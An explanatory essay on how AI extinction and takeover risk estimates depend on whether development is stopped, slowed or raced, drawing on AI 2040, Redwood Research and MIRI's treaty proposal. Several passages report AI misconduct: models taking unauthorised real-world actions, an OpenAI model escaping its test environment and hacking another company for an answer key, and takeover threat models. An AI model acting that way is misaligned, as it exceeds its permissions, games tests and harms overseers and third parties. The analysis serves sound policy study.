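# How the risk of extinction from AI depends on whether development is stopped, slowed or run at full speed

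## What a conditional risk estimate says

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems far more capable than today's will kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Experts mostly worry that people might use powerful AI to make weapons such as engineered diseases, or might lose control of the AI systems themselves. Neither has happened, so there are no past cases to count. Experts instead state their personal judgments as percentages, which the field calls "p(doom)". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of the technology, has put his figure at 10–20%. He also told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

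Most of these figures are single numbers, although the danger presumably depends on what people do. A conditional estimate is the probability of catastrophe given a stated course of action, such as every country stopping building more capable AI, or companies building it as fast as they can. Someone might think the risk is close to zero in the first case and very large in the second, and a single overall percentage would hide that difference. Conditional estimates are still judgments, but the question is better defined.

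### Extinction, existential catastrophe and takeover

Human extinction means that no people are left. Existential catastrophe covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends. AI takeover is an irreversible loss of human control to AI systems, whether or not it kills everyone. "Doom" can mean any of these depending on the speaker, and the essay *Levels of Doom* adds that speakers tend not to specify when the outcome should be judged.

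*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, considers what would happen if misaligned AIs, meaning systems that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions, seized effectively all power. Its guess is that such a takeover would have a 25% chance of killing every human within 300 years, and would on average kill about half of the people now living. AIs with no motive to spare humans would probably kill them as a by-product of industrial growth. But sparing them would probably delay that growth by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources eventually within reach, so even a faint preference for human survival might be enough for the AIs to spare them.

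The 25% depends heavily on a guess that there is about an 85% chance AIs would have at least that faint preference. One reader who replied to the post put the chance at no more than 10–15%, which on the same reasoning makes extinction the likely result of a takeover. So two people who both put the chance of a takeover at 20% could differ on the chance of a takeover that leads to extinction, with one putting it at 5% and the other at about 17%. A terrorist group with an AI-designed pathogen might also cause extinction without a takeover.

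Definitions differ among scholars too. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, counts extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as failures to survive. It does not count a world in which AI systems hold political power but let humans run their private lives, which many others would call a takeover. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades loss-of-control events on two scales, one for how many people they harm and how badly, and the other for how hard the harm is to interrupt. Takeover in the sense above is at the hardest-to-interrupt end of the second scale but could fall almost anywhere on the first.

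### Stop, pause, slowdown and full speed

A stop is a worldwide halt to building more capable AI, with no set end date. Existing systems stay in use. A halt by one company while its rivals carry on does not count as a stop. A pause is a halt meant to end after a set time or once a condition is met, such as the development of a reliable test for dangerous behaviour. A slowdown is continued development at a deliberately limited rate, which governments might impose by capping the computing power that anyone may use to train a system. Full speed is development as fast as money, chips and competition allow, with no other binding limits.

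Cappelen and colleagues describe a range of bans that could count as a stop. The mildest, which is the stop defined above, permits today's systems and forbids stronger ones, but the line between the two is fuzzy. A stricter ban would outlaw machine learning altogether, and the most radical would outlaw programming languages.

### How the overall number is made

Let $C$ stand for catastrophe and $A_1, A_2, \dots$ for courses of action, of which exactly one will happen. The overall risk is then

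$$P(C) = \sum_i P(A_i)\,P(C \mid A_i),$$

that is, the chance of each course times the risk under it, added up. Take an invented forecaster, Ann, who expects one of three things: a stop, a slowdown, or a race at full speed.

| Course | Chance of it | Ann's risk under it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Slowdown | 30% | 15% | 4.5% |
| Race | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Overall | | | 34.6% |

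Ann's p(doom) is about 35%. Ben also says 35%, but he thinks the risk is the same whatever anyone does. Perhaps he thinks people building AI in secret would break any ban, and that how the technology turns out is mostly luck. Although their overall estimates match, they disagree completely about what to do. On Ann's figures, switching from a guaranteed race to a guaranteed slowdown removes 35 percentage points of risk, and even moving ten points of probability from the race to the stop lowers her p(doom) by about five points. On Ben's figures, changing the pace doesn't reduce the risk at all, and since a stop has drawbacks, he would tell the world to keep building and collect the benefits.

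Ann's overall estimate also depends on what she expects to happen politically. Suppose she now thinks a stop is 50% likely, a slowdown 30% and a race 20%. Her p(doom) drops to 15%, though she has learned nothing new about AI. A low p(doom) can therefore depend on the expectation that people will become alarmed and act, and a minister who relaxes on hearing "15%" removes part of the basis for that estimate.

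There is another way to do the bookkeeping. Cappelen and colleagues picture four barriers between humanity and destruction: the science stalls, humanity bans the research, the AIs turn out to have goals that leave people unharmed, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. The forecaster estimates the chance that each barrier fails, supposing the earlier ones have failed already, and multiplies. With an 80% chance of failure at each, the result is 41%. Drop the factor for the ban and it is 51%, which is roughly the conditional estimate for a world without one. (In this scheme a ban that works brings the risk to zero, whereas Ann leaves 1% for things going wrong under a stop.)

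Multiplying the probabilities of many stages can give a misleadingly low result. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a blogger who reasoned in stages, cites a warning about this by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. People tend to give middling probabilities, so listing enough stages can push the apparent chance of anything towards zero. Eight stages at 80% each multiply to only 17%. People also forget that there may be other ways to reach a stage, and they don't adjust their estimate for each stage enough to reflect that the earlier ones have been passed. Ann's weighted average does not shrink in this way, because it always lies between her lowest and highest conditional estimates, but she has to make more guesses.

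Neither method adds any evidence, and a reader can tell little from a bare percentage about how much evidence there was to begin with. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. A sensible guess at the chance of rolling a star is one in three, but the true chance could be anything from one in six to four in six. An expert's 25% for catastrophe could likewise come from someone with solid grounds for a one-in-four chance, or from someone who is more than 99% ignorant and whose little evidence happens to split one to three. Ann's 50% for a race could also be either a considered view or a guess based on almost nothing.

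### By when?

Ann's estimate of a 1% risk under a stop needs an end date. Suppose it covers the years to 2040, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that the stop collapses at some point after that and a race follows, with her usual 50% risk of extinction. Her risk under a stop is then 1% by 2040 and about 26% with no end date. If a race began now, nearly all of its danger would fall before 2040, so her estimate for it is 50% in both cases. Removing the end date therefore shrinks the advantage of the stop from 49 percentage points to about 24, even though her opinions haven't changed.

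Differing time horizons are a large part of why people misunderstand each other about bans. Cappelen and colleagues use a horizon of a few thousand years, so they count a ban as a way of surviving only if it lasts that long. A forecaster asked about the next decade needs it to last only ten years. Ann's 26% is also based on the assumption that the world after a collapse is as dangerous as the world today. Whether that is true depends on what people do with the years gained, and on whether danger builds up with time spent waiting (a state risk) or comes with each move to a new level of capability (a step risk).

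### Seeing a pause and imposing one

"How risky are the worlds in which there is a pause?" and "How much would a pause reduce the risk?" are different questions, and their answers can even point in opposite directions. Nobody knows whether alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, will turn out to be hard or easy. The next example also uses invented numbers.

| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy |
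|---|---|---|
| Chance that this is the case | 50% | 50% |
| Risk without a pause | 80% | 20% |
| Risk with a pause | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that a pause happens | 80% | 10% |

A pause lowers the risk in both columns. But pauses happen mostly in the left one, because that is where frightening accidents happen and accidents are what make governments act. Anyone who sorted these worlds by outcome would find catastrophe in 54% of those that paused and in only 31% of those that didn't. The pause looks like a menace. Impose one everywhere, regardless of accidents, and the risk is 35%, against 50% if nobody ever pauses. (Hospital patients die more often than people at home, for much the same reason.)

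Pauses that follow accidents are a realistic case. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that anyone who hopes for a ban should be ready to use AI accidents to win one. Such a pause has already happened on a small scale. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, took steps in 2026 to pause training while they investigated tests in which their models had taken unauthorised actions in the real world.

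The bias can also run the other way, making a pause look more effective than it is. A worldwide pause with working inspections would require unusually capable governments, which would probably also do other useful things, such as funding good safety research and writing sensible rules for the restart. Worlds with such a pause might be quite safe, but only partly because of the pause. A weak government would not become more capable by passing the same law.

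Statisticians write $P(C \mid \text{pause})$ for the risk where a pause is observed and $P(C \mid do(\text{pause}))$ for the risk if someone brings one about. The weighted sum above uses the first quantity, but advice on whether to pause requires the second. Ann's figures seemed to favour a slowdown only on the assumption that the two were equal for her, which a careful interviewer would check.

### The dispute of September 2026

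On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, Constantin (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views and that a senior Pentagon official had dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" in the next few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed all three posts, along with critics' reply that the companies were hyping their products.

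The public heard one alarming number, but the posts describe different events with different deadlines, and none gives the risk under different courses of action. Hubinger's 10% therefore doesn't show how much he thinks the risk depends on whether development is stopped, slowed or run at full speed. He may think it depends a lot, because he called the risk from existing models "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, and placed the danger in future systems that improve themselves. If nobody builds those systems, most of the risk he estimated should disappear, though he did not say how much.

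Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, came closer to a conditional claim. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he expects a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) without more robust alignment, and adds that "most people could die" in that case. He states the condition and treats the loss of control and the deaths as separate outcomes. He does not say there how likely the condition is, although Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of such a loss in the very near term.

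Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon never said what anyone should do about it. A single overall probability could not have answered that. A senator deciding how to vote on Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, for example, would want two estimates, the risk with the ban and the risk without it. Lab staff who keep building also have a conditional argument. Nolan reported that Marks gave fear of "less responsible" competitors as one reason the companies carry on. This implies that the risk if one careful company quits may be no lower than if it stays. That could well be true, but it doesn't tell us what happens if all the companies stop.

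## What forecasters estimate for each pace of development

Few people have published estimates of the risk from AI under several courses of action, and most of them work together. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published an early set in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), which describes five futures ordered by how much political will there is to deal with the risk.

Under Plan A, countries cooperate closely and allow about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years of lead time and devotes it to safety. Under Plan C, the leading company can devote only its own lead over competitors to safety, perhaps two to nine months, and then hurriedly hands the remaining work to its AIs. Under Plan D, the company has little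 interest in safety, and a small internal team does what it can with limited computing power. Plan E involves almost no safety effort.

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Speed accounts for only part of this gap, because safety effort and competence also fall from one plan to the next. He nevertheless advises people to work mainly on Plans C and D. Working on the safest plan can be a poor use of effort if governments are unlikely to adopt it.

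### The five plans of AI 2040

In July 2026 Greenblatt and five co-authors published a much longer comparison, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. It is a year-by-year scenario in which the US and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and the group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit, was already known for *AI 2027*, a forecast of a race that ends in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

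In the scenario the US president faces a choice in 2029. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, sets out the options, along with the odds that five of the six authors gave for each one actually happening:

- Plan A is a verified slowdown. The US and China inspect each other's data centres, make nearly all AI research public and raise the permitted level of capability in step. Odds: 3–15%.
- Plan B is sabotage. The US attacks China's AI programme, by hacking or by force, and spends the extra lead on safety. Odds: 8–15%.
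- Plan C is a short slowdown that uses up some of the US lead over China. Odds: 10–20% if the leading company does this of its own accord, and 8–25% if domestic regulation brings it about, a variant that the authors label C+.
- Plan D is the race. Companies automate AI research at nearly full speed and spend little on safety, though at least 1% of their resources. Odds: 25–50%.
- Plan S is a shutdown. Almost every country halts work on more capable AI indefinitely, while existing models keep running. The authors give no separate odds for it.

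All five think the race is the most likely path. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, puts it at 50%, and Eli Lifland, at the low end, puts it at 25%. Plan A is unlikely by either of two reported ranges. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, gives 5–20%, while Hamamoto gives 3–15%. The difference may be because the interview's range is for Plan A "or something like it". The authors have also revised the scenario since July.

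Lifland also estimated each plan's chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI. His figures, as reported by Hamamoto, imply a takeover risk of 28% under Plan A, 50% under Plan B, 55% under C+, 60% under C and 75% under D. These are his middle estimates across better and worse ways of carrying out each plan, assuming somebody attempts it from early 2029. He says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers but confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D.

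He also estimated that going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that could take over would take about six years under Plan A, two or three under Plan B, 1.5 under C+, 1.1 under C and one under D. Risk falls unevenly as this time grows. Moving from D to C adds about five weeks and lowers the risk by 15 percentage points, while moving from C to C+ adds about five months and lowers it by only five. Either the first few weeks reduce risk far more than the later months, or much of the benefit of Plan C comes from something other than time. A company willing to give up part of its lead for safety is probably more careful in other ways too.

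The future could still go badly if people keep control of AI. Lifland puts the chance of a great future at 42% under Plan A and 10% under Plan D. (Hamamoto first reported the 42% as the team's estimate that the plan would succeed, and later corrected this.) If a takeover rules out a great future, these estimates imply that the chance of a great future when people keep control is 58% under Plan A and 40% under Plan D. So Lifland seems to think that racing does damage even when AIs don't take over. The authors also worry that a race could lead to war between great powers, or to a president or chief executive using AI to become a dictator.

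### How far the co-authors differ

The six authors agree on a recommendation but estimate the risks differently. For Plan C, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a misaligned takeover at roughly 70%, Lifland and Romeo Dean at about 50%, Brendan Halstead at about a third and Greenblatt at about 20%. Lifland gave 60% in his own comparison, which gives some idea of how much these estimates depend on the exact definition of a plan. For Plan D, the estimates range from 45% (Greenblatt) to 90% (Kokotajlo).

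The estimates for Plan A run only from 19% to 30%. The authors disagree far more about the danger of hurrying than about the danger of going slowly. This makes sense if they mainly disagree about how hard alignment will be. Someone who thinks it is easy expects companies to manage it even in a rush, while someone who thinks it is hard expects them to fail in a rush but can still hope that a decade would be enough.

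Greenblatt's 7% estimate from the previous year is well below the 19–30% range, although both are for a plan called "Plan A". He may have become more pessimistic, but the plans also differ. His version assumes strong international cooperation and ten years for the work, while the later estimates also cover imperfect attempts. "The risk under Plan A" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies whose plan it is and whether the figure is for attempting the plan or succeeding at it.

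According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo puts the chance of "total catastrophe" at roughly 15% even if the world adopts Plan A, the plan its authors like best, and compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. His estimate for the race is six times as high. The 15% figure is hard to reconcile with the authors' estimates of takeover under Plan A, none of which is below 19%. He may have had a well-executed version of the plan in mind, or he may not count every takeover as a total catastrophe.

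### The example of enforced risk limits

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) covers what the US could do without waiting for China. Its most ambitious proposal is to regulate risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as a company's employees would estimate the chance that the company's work over some coming period causes an existential catastrophe. The government would average their estimates and require every company to stay below a set limit.

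The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical example in which the assessors think that, at full speed, AI would take 1.5 years to go from automating all coding to beating top human experts at virtually everything, and that this would carry a 75% chance of irreversible takeover. With the limits in force, the risk might fall to around 40%. It falls no further because the US in this example is acting alone and has to stay ahead of China. The paper's authors say they are "highly uncertain" about how fast takeoff will be and how hard alignment is. They offer the figures only "for the sake of example", so it would be a mistake to quote them as a forecast.

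The example does show how a monthly limit adds up. The authors suppose that there are three leading companies and translate the 40% into an average of about 1% per company per month. Three companies at 1% each make a combined risk of about 3% a month, so the total after $n$ months is

$$1 - (1 - 0.03)^n.$$

If every company stays at the ceiling, the total risk reaches 40% after about 17 months, close to the length of the full-speed takeoff. If the limits also stretched takeoff to three years, the total would be 67%, not much better than the race. By this formula, a slowdown reduces the total only if the monthly risk falls by a larger factor than the number of months grows. A 75% risk over 18 months works out at about 2.5% per company per month, so even if takeoff took no longer, the regulator would have to more than halve the monthly risk to bring the total down to 40%.

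The authors admit that 1% a month is "enormously high" for a safety limit. US aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The authors still expect that companies would find even 1% hard to achieve. The nearest plan in *AI 2040* is C+, where domestic regulation slows the companies down, and Lifland estimates the risk under that plan at 55%. The 15-point gap may just reflect the difference between regulation that works as intended and the regulation a government would probably manage, but we can't confirm that from invented figures.

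### Estimates that name no policy

Most published estimates don't specify a course of action, but some bear on pace indirectly. In February 2026, 59 AI safety leaders answered a survey about the risk from AI and about when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Those who expected AGI later tended to give slightly lower estimates of the risk, as one might expect if slower progress is safer. The correlation is −0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one, so differences over timing account for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates. With so few people, the true correlation could easily be zero. If all 59 answered both questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above 0.

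Even a strong correlation between when forecasters expect AGI and how much risk they see would not measure the effect of a slowdown. Someone might expect AGI in 2045 and consider the risk low, both because current methods seem weak. We can't infer from those answers what would happen if current methods turned out to be powerful and governments held them back until 2045. For much the same reason, a weak correlation is not evidence against slowing down.

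AI researchers in general put the risk lower than *AI 2040* does. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity was 5%. Another group answered a narrower question, about the same outcome happening because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that contains it, so the wording alone probably moved the answers by several points. The respondents also disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

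Professional forecasters have given lower figures still. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predicting world events) put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI specialist put it at 3%. Both estimates were made before ChatGPT was widely used, and some participants have presumably changed their minds since.

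An overall estimate does put a ceiling on the conditional ones. Since the overall risk is a weighted average, no single course of action can contribute more than the total:

$$P(C \mid \text{race}) \le \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{race})}.$$

A researcher who gives the median answer of 5% and thinks there is a 30% chance of a race can put the risk under a race at no more than about 17%, and only that high if every other course is perfectly safe. To agree with Lifland's 75%, the researcher would have to put the chance of a race below 7%. Hardly anyone who follows the industry would say that, so the typical survey respondent must think racing is much less dangerous than Lifland does, and must therefore expect a slowdown to reduce the risk by much less.

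The "survival stories" of Cappelen and colleagues can help explain such disagreements. In each story, one of four barriers to extinction holds. Someone who gives each barrier a 50% chance of failing gets an overall risk of 6%, and someone who gives each a 90% chance of failing gets 66%. One of the barriers is a ban, and without it these risks rise to 12.5% and 73%.

Two people who both think the world needs a ban may therefore differ by 60 percentage points on the risk without one. Comparing their estimates for each barrier shows whether they disagree about the science, the AIs' goals or people's ability to catch dangerous systems. The calculation is not evidence that a ban would be safe, because zero risk under a lasting ban is one of its assumptions.

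### Differences between plans and between people

The table below lists the figures. Lifland's figures and Greenblatt's later ones come from Hamamoto's article. Kokotajlo's first figure comes from 80,000 Hours, and the other two come from Hamamoto's article.

| Who | Event | Most cautious course rated | In between | Least cautious course rated | No course named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2025 | AI takeover | 7% | – | 75% | – |
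| Greenblatt, 2026 | Misaligned takeover | – | about 20% | 45% | – |
| Lifland, 2026 | Misaligned takeover | 28% | 50–60% | 75% | – |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | "Total catastrophe" in the first case, misaligned takeover in the others | about 15% | about 70% | 90% | – |
| AI Futures Project, invented example | Irreversible takeover | about 40% | – | 75% | – |
| AI researchers, median | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | – | – | – | 5% or 10% |
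| AI specialists in the 2022 tournament, median | Extinction by 2100 | – | – | – | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, median | Extinction by 2100 | – | – | – | 0.38% |

Lifland's estimates vary by 47 percentage points depending on the plan. The co-authors' estimates for the same plan vary by 50 points for Plan C and 45 for Plan D. Within this group, which forecaster is right matters about as much as which plan the world follows. Greenblatt estimates a lower risk from a race than Kokotajlo does from a modest slowdown.

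They agree more closely on how much a small slowdown would reduce the risk. Moving from Plan D to Plan C lowers it by about 25 percentage points in Greenblatt's estimate, 20 in Kokotajlo's and 15 in Lifland's. A government that trusted these three could therefore estimate roughly what it would gain by slowing down a little, even if it was very unsure whether the risk from racing was 45% or 90%. This agreement doesn't extend to the surveyed researchers, since anyone who puts the risk under a race at 17% or less can't expect a slowdown to lower it by 20 points.

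Nearly all the conditional figures are for takeover, and the figures for extinction would be lower. Redwood Research guessed that a takeover has a 25% chance of killing everyone. On that guess, Lifland's 28% for Plan A and 75% for the race become about 7% and 19%, and the gap between them shrinks from 47 percentage points to 12. The gap would be closer to 40 points for a reader who thinks AIs are unlikely to care at all about human survival. Applying the same fraction to every plan is also a simplification, since an AI developed through a decade of careful work might be more inclined to spare people than one developed in a race.

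### How good the evidence is

Six people produced nearly all the conditional estimates. Greenblatt wrote the 2025 plans and co-wrote *AI 2040*, and the organisation that published *AI 2040* also produced the August example. The 75% estimates that appear in all three are therefore not independent, and they do not all estimate the same thing. Greenblatt gives 75% for almost no safety effort, whereas Lifland gives it for a race with at least 1% of resources going to safety, a case Greenblatt puts at 45%.

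Published estimates of the risk at each pace probably also reflect a selection effect. People who believe that the pace of AI development makes a large difference have a reason to estimate the risk for each plan, while those who think it makes no difference, or that the danger is imaginary, usually don't bother. If so, the published estimates show a larger effect of pace than a survey of everybody would. Nobody appears to have run such a survey.

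The estimates draw partly on tabletop exercises, in which players take the parts of governments, companies and the AIs themselves. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his team has run about 100 of them. About ten began with the US and China already wanting a deal like Plan A, and these went much better on average. Roughly two of the ten went badly. In those, the governments restricted computing power without requiring openness about research and learned little about alignment for several years. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Such exercises can reveal how officials might mishandle a deal. They are much less useful for estimating the chance of a takeover, because the person playing the AIs decides whether the AIs are misaligned, and the result often depends on that decision.

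The team does have a record on the speed of AI progress. In August 2026 it estimated that progress was about 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted, a respectable result for a forecast that many people thought wild. But predicting how quickly AI improves is a different skill from predicting whether it will turn on people, and nobody has a record on the latter because no takeover has happened.

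*AI 2040* also examines Plan A much more closely than the alternatives, which get only short scenarios. Larsen (2026) argues in *Plan A* that writing a proposal out as a detailed story exposes hidden difficulties, and that nobody has done this for rival proposals in anything like the same depth. The closer scrutiny might have made Plan A look worse by comparison, because its authors have had more opportunity to find its flaws, although their attachment to a plan they spent a year on would make it look better. Larsen says that the team still has "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy.

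Lifland's comparison includes no risk figure for Plan S, the only one of the five plans that stops development. Even under Plan A, the most cautious plan he rated, developers keep building more capable AI for years and resume the approach to superintelligence in 2040. The authors think a shutdown might turn out better than Plan A, but expect it would plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so.

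## Why a complete stop would bring AI risk near zero, and for how long

There is a simple argument that a shutdown would keep the risk of AI takeover close to zero for as long as it held. A takeover requires an AI system capable of it, and no such system exists today. If everyone stops building more capable AI now, none will exist while the shutdown lasts.

The reasoning is hard to fault, but it depends on three conditions. Today's models must be too weak to take over, even when people combine them or train them a little further. The limit on new models must be low enough to keep them that weak. And somebody must be able to enforce the stop in every country, because a single dangerous system anywhere would bring the risk back.

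The main evidence on the risk from today's models is that huge numbers of people use them and they haven't taken over. One reader replying to the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* put the chance of extinction or a loss of any real human control at 98% if the leading companies continue their research. But the same reader was content to leave widely used models running, reasoning that they probably couldn't cause a loss of control however anyone combined them.

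The margin of safety may be shrinking, though. Kokotajlo and 80,000 Hours discussed an incident in which an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment and hack another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key. This is far short of taking over the world, but a takeover would need similar skills. Models that a company has trained but not released haven't been tested by wide use, so a stop would need separate rules for them.

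### The case made by Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most extreme case for a stop. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with the present understanding of AI would lead to human extinction. If they are right, slowing down helps only if it delays superintelligence until people understand AI far better, and any plan that reaches superintelligence sooner carries an extinction risk near 100%.

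Their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, think a much lower estimate would justify the same policy. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start from the 10% that many experts give. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This is a good argument for a stop only if the stop would leave a risk much lower than 10%. That remaining risk depends on how long the stop lasts.

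Their draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell before training a model whether it will be that capable, so the draft limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, which can be measured.

| Training run | Rule in the draft | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | No approval needed | About a week's work for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips |
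| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it, and it may use only listed methods | 16 H100s would take two years to reach the upper end |
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned | The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Further training of existing models, above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Banned | 50 to 100 existing models had passed $10^{24}$ by mid-2025 |

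The ban's limit is slightly below the computing used to train models that were near the state of the art in August 2025. Methods have improved since, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run at the limit in December 2026 would produce a model as capable as one that took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in August 2025, a little more than DeepSeek-V3 used. That is probably still safe, since people already use stronger models, but a fixed limit allows more capable models every year.

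Limits on training do little if people can hide the chips. Governments would therefore have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored sites. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. The draft also bans research into better general-purpose AI, which perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do. The US and China would lead the coalition and each have a veto. If a country kept breaking the rules, members could escalate from sanctions to disrupting its projects. Existing models would stay in use, and the coalition could approve new systems for things like medicine and self-driving cars.

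Scher and colleagues want all this in place before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once a model exists that is dangerous merely to run, inspectors have to control the computers that could run it as well as those that could train its successor. An AI that can do AI research might also discover methods that need far fewer chips. But stopping early requires governments to act before there is much to frighten them, and the researchers accept that the political will does not yet exist.

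*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) recommends that governments build an "Off Switch", the chip tracking, legal powers and institutions needed to stop AI development, even if they don't yet agree that they should use it. A "Halt" could then begin with an emergency response if an AI system were already out of control. A pause of months or years would follow, perhaps in the US alone at first, and then a global moratorium lasting years, decades or centuries.

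Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as "low" under a halt, "mid" in a world where rivals hold each other back by threatening sabotage, and "high" under either a US government race or light regulation like today's. These ratings are labels, not probabilities, and they come from people who favour the halt. But they do list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks, which seems fair.

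The halt would end when people were justifiably confident that resuming development would not cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues suggest possible tests, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and a single, globally monitored project to build it. A halt with conditions like these is technically a pause, but governments would have to plan for a stop because nobody knows whether the world would ever meet them.

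### How quickly the risk comes back

Suppose that a stop breaks down at a constant rate $q$ a year, and that the race that follows carries a risk $r$ of catastrophe. The chance that the stop survives for $T$ years is $e^{-qT}$, so the risk by year $T$ is

$$r\,(1 - e^{-qT}).$$

For simplicity, the calculation counts any catastrophe as happening in the year the stop fails, and leaves out any danger while the stop holds. The table uses invented values of 3% a year for the breakdown rate and 50% for the risk from the race.

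| Years since the stop began | Chance that it has broken down | Risk of catastrophe so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 26% | 13% |
| 30 | 59% | 30% |
| 100 | 95% | 48% |

With these values, the risk is near zero for a year or two, but after a century it is almost as high as it would have been without the stop. Keeping the risk below 1% for 30 years would require an annual breakdown rate of about 0.07%, or one chance in 1,500.

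This is too gloomy if people do something useful with the time. Suppose that each year of the stop lowers the later risk at a rate $s$, so that a race beginning after $t$ years carries a risk of $re^{-st}$ instead of $r$. Adding up over every date on which the stop could fail gives the eventual risk:

$$\int_0^\infty q e^{-qt}\, r e^{-st}\, dt = \frac{rq}{q+s}.$$

If $s$ is 5%, which is also an invented value, the eventual risk is about 19% instead of 50%. Doubling $s$ through more productive research lowers it to about 12%. Halving $q$ through a sturdier treaty has the same effect, because the risk depends only on the ratio of $s$ to $q$. Getting the risk near zero either way would be hard, since an eventual risk of 1% requires $s$ to be 49 times as large as $q$.

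World leaders might also lift the stop deliberately once the later risk was low enough. Waiting for it to fall from 50% to 5% would take 46 years at this rate of progress, and the stop would have only a 25% chance of lasting that long. The later risk falls only if $s$ is positive. If nobody made any progress, $s$ would be zero and the stop would only postpone the danger. If the world spent the time accumulating chips that made the next race faster, $s$ would be negative and the stop would add to the danger.

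*AI 2040* has the nearest thing to a published value for $q$. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, it estimates a 48% chance that its own deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. That is about 6.5% a year if the rate is constant, which would raise the eventual risk in the example from 19% to 28%. The estimate is for Plan A, where AI development continues under limits, and Kokotajlo guesses that a shutdown would be less stable. But a seriously impaired deal might still prevent a full race, so the rate could also be too high.

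### What wears a stop down

Arms agreements don't have a very reassuring record. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives two examples in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The US–Russian limits on long-range nuclear weapons held for a few decades, but tensions over Ukraine led to their suspension in 2023, and they expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Barnett and Scher also say a halt would have to be stronger than the Iran deal to survive changes of government.

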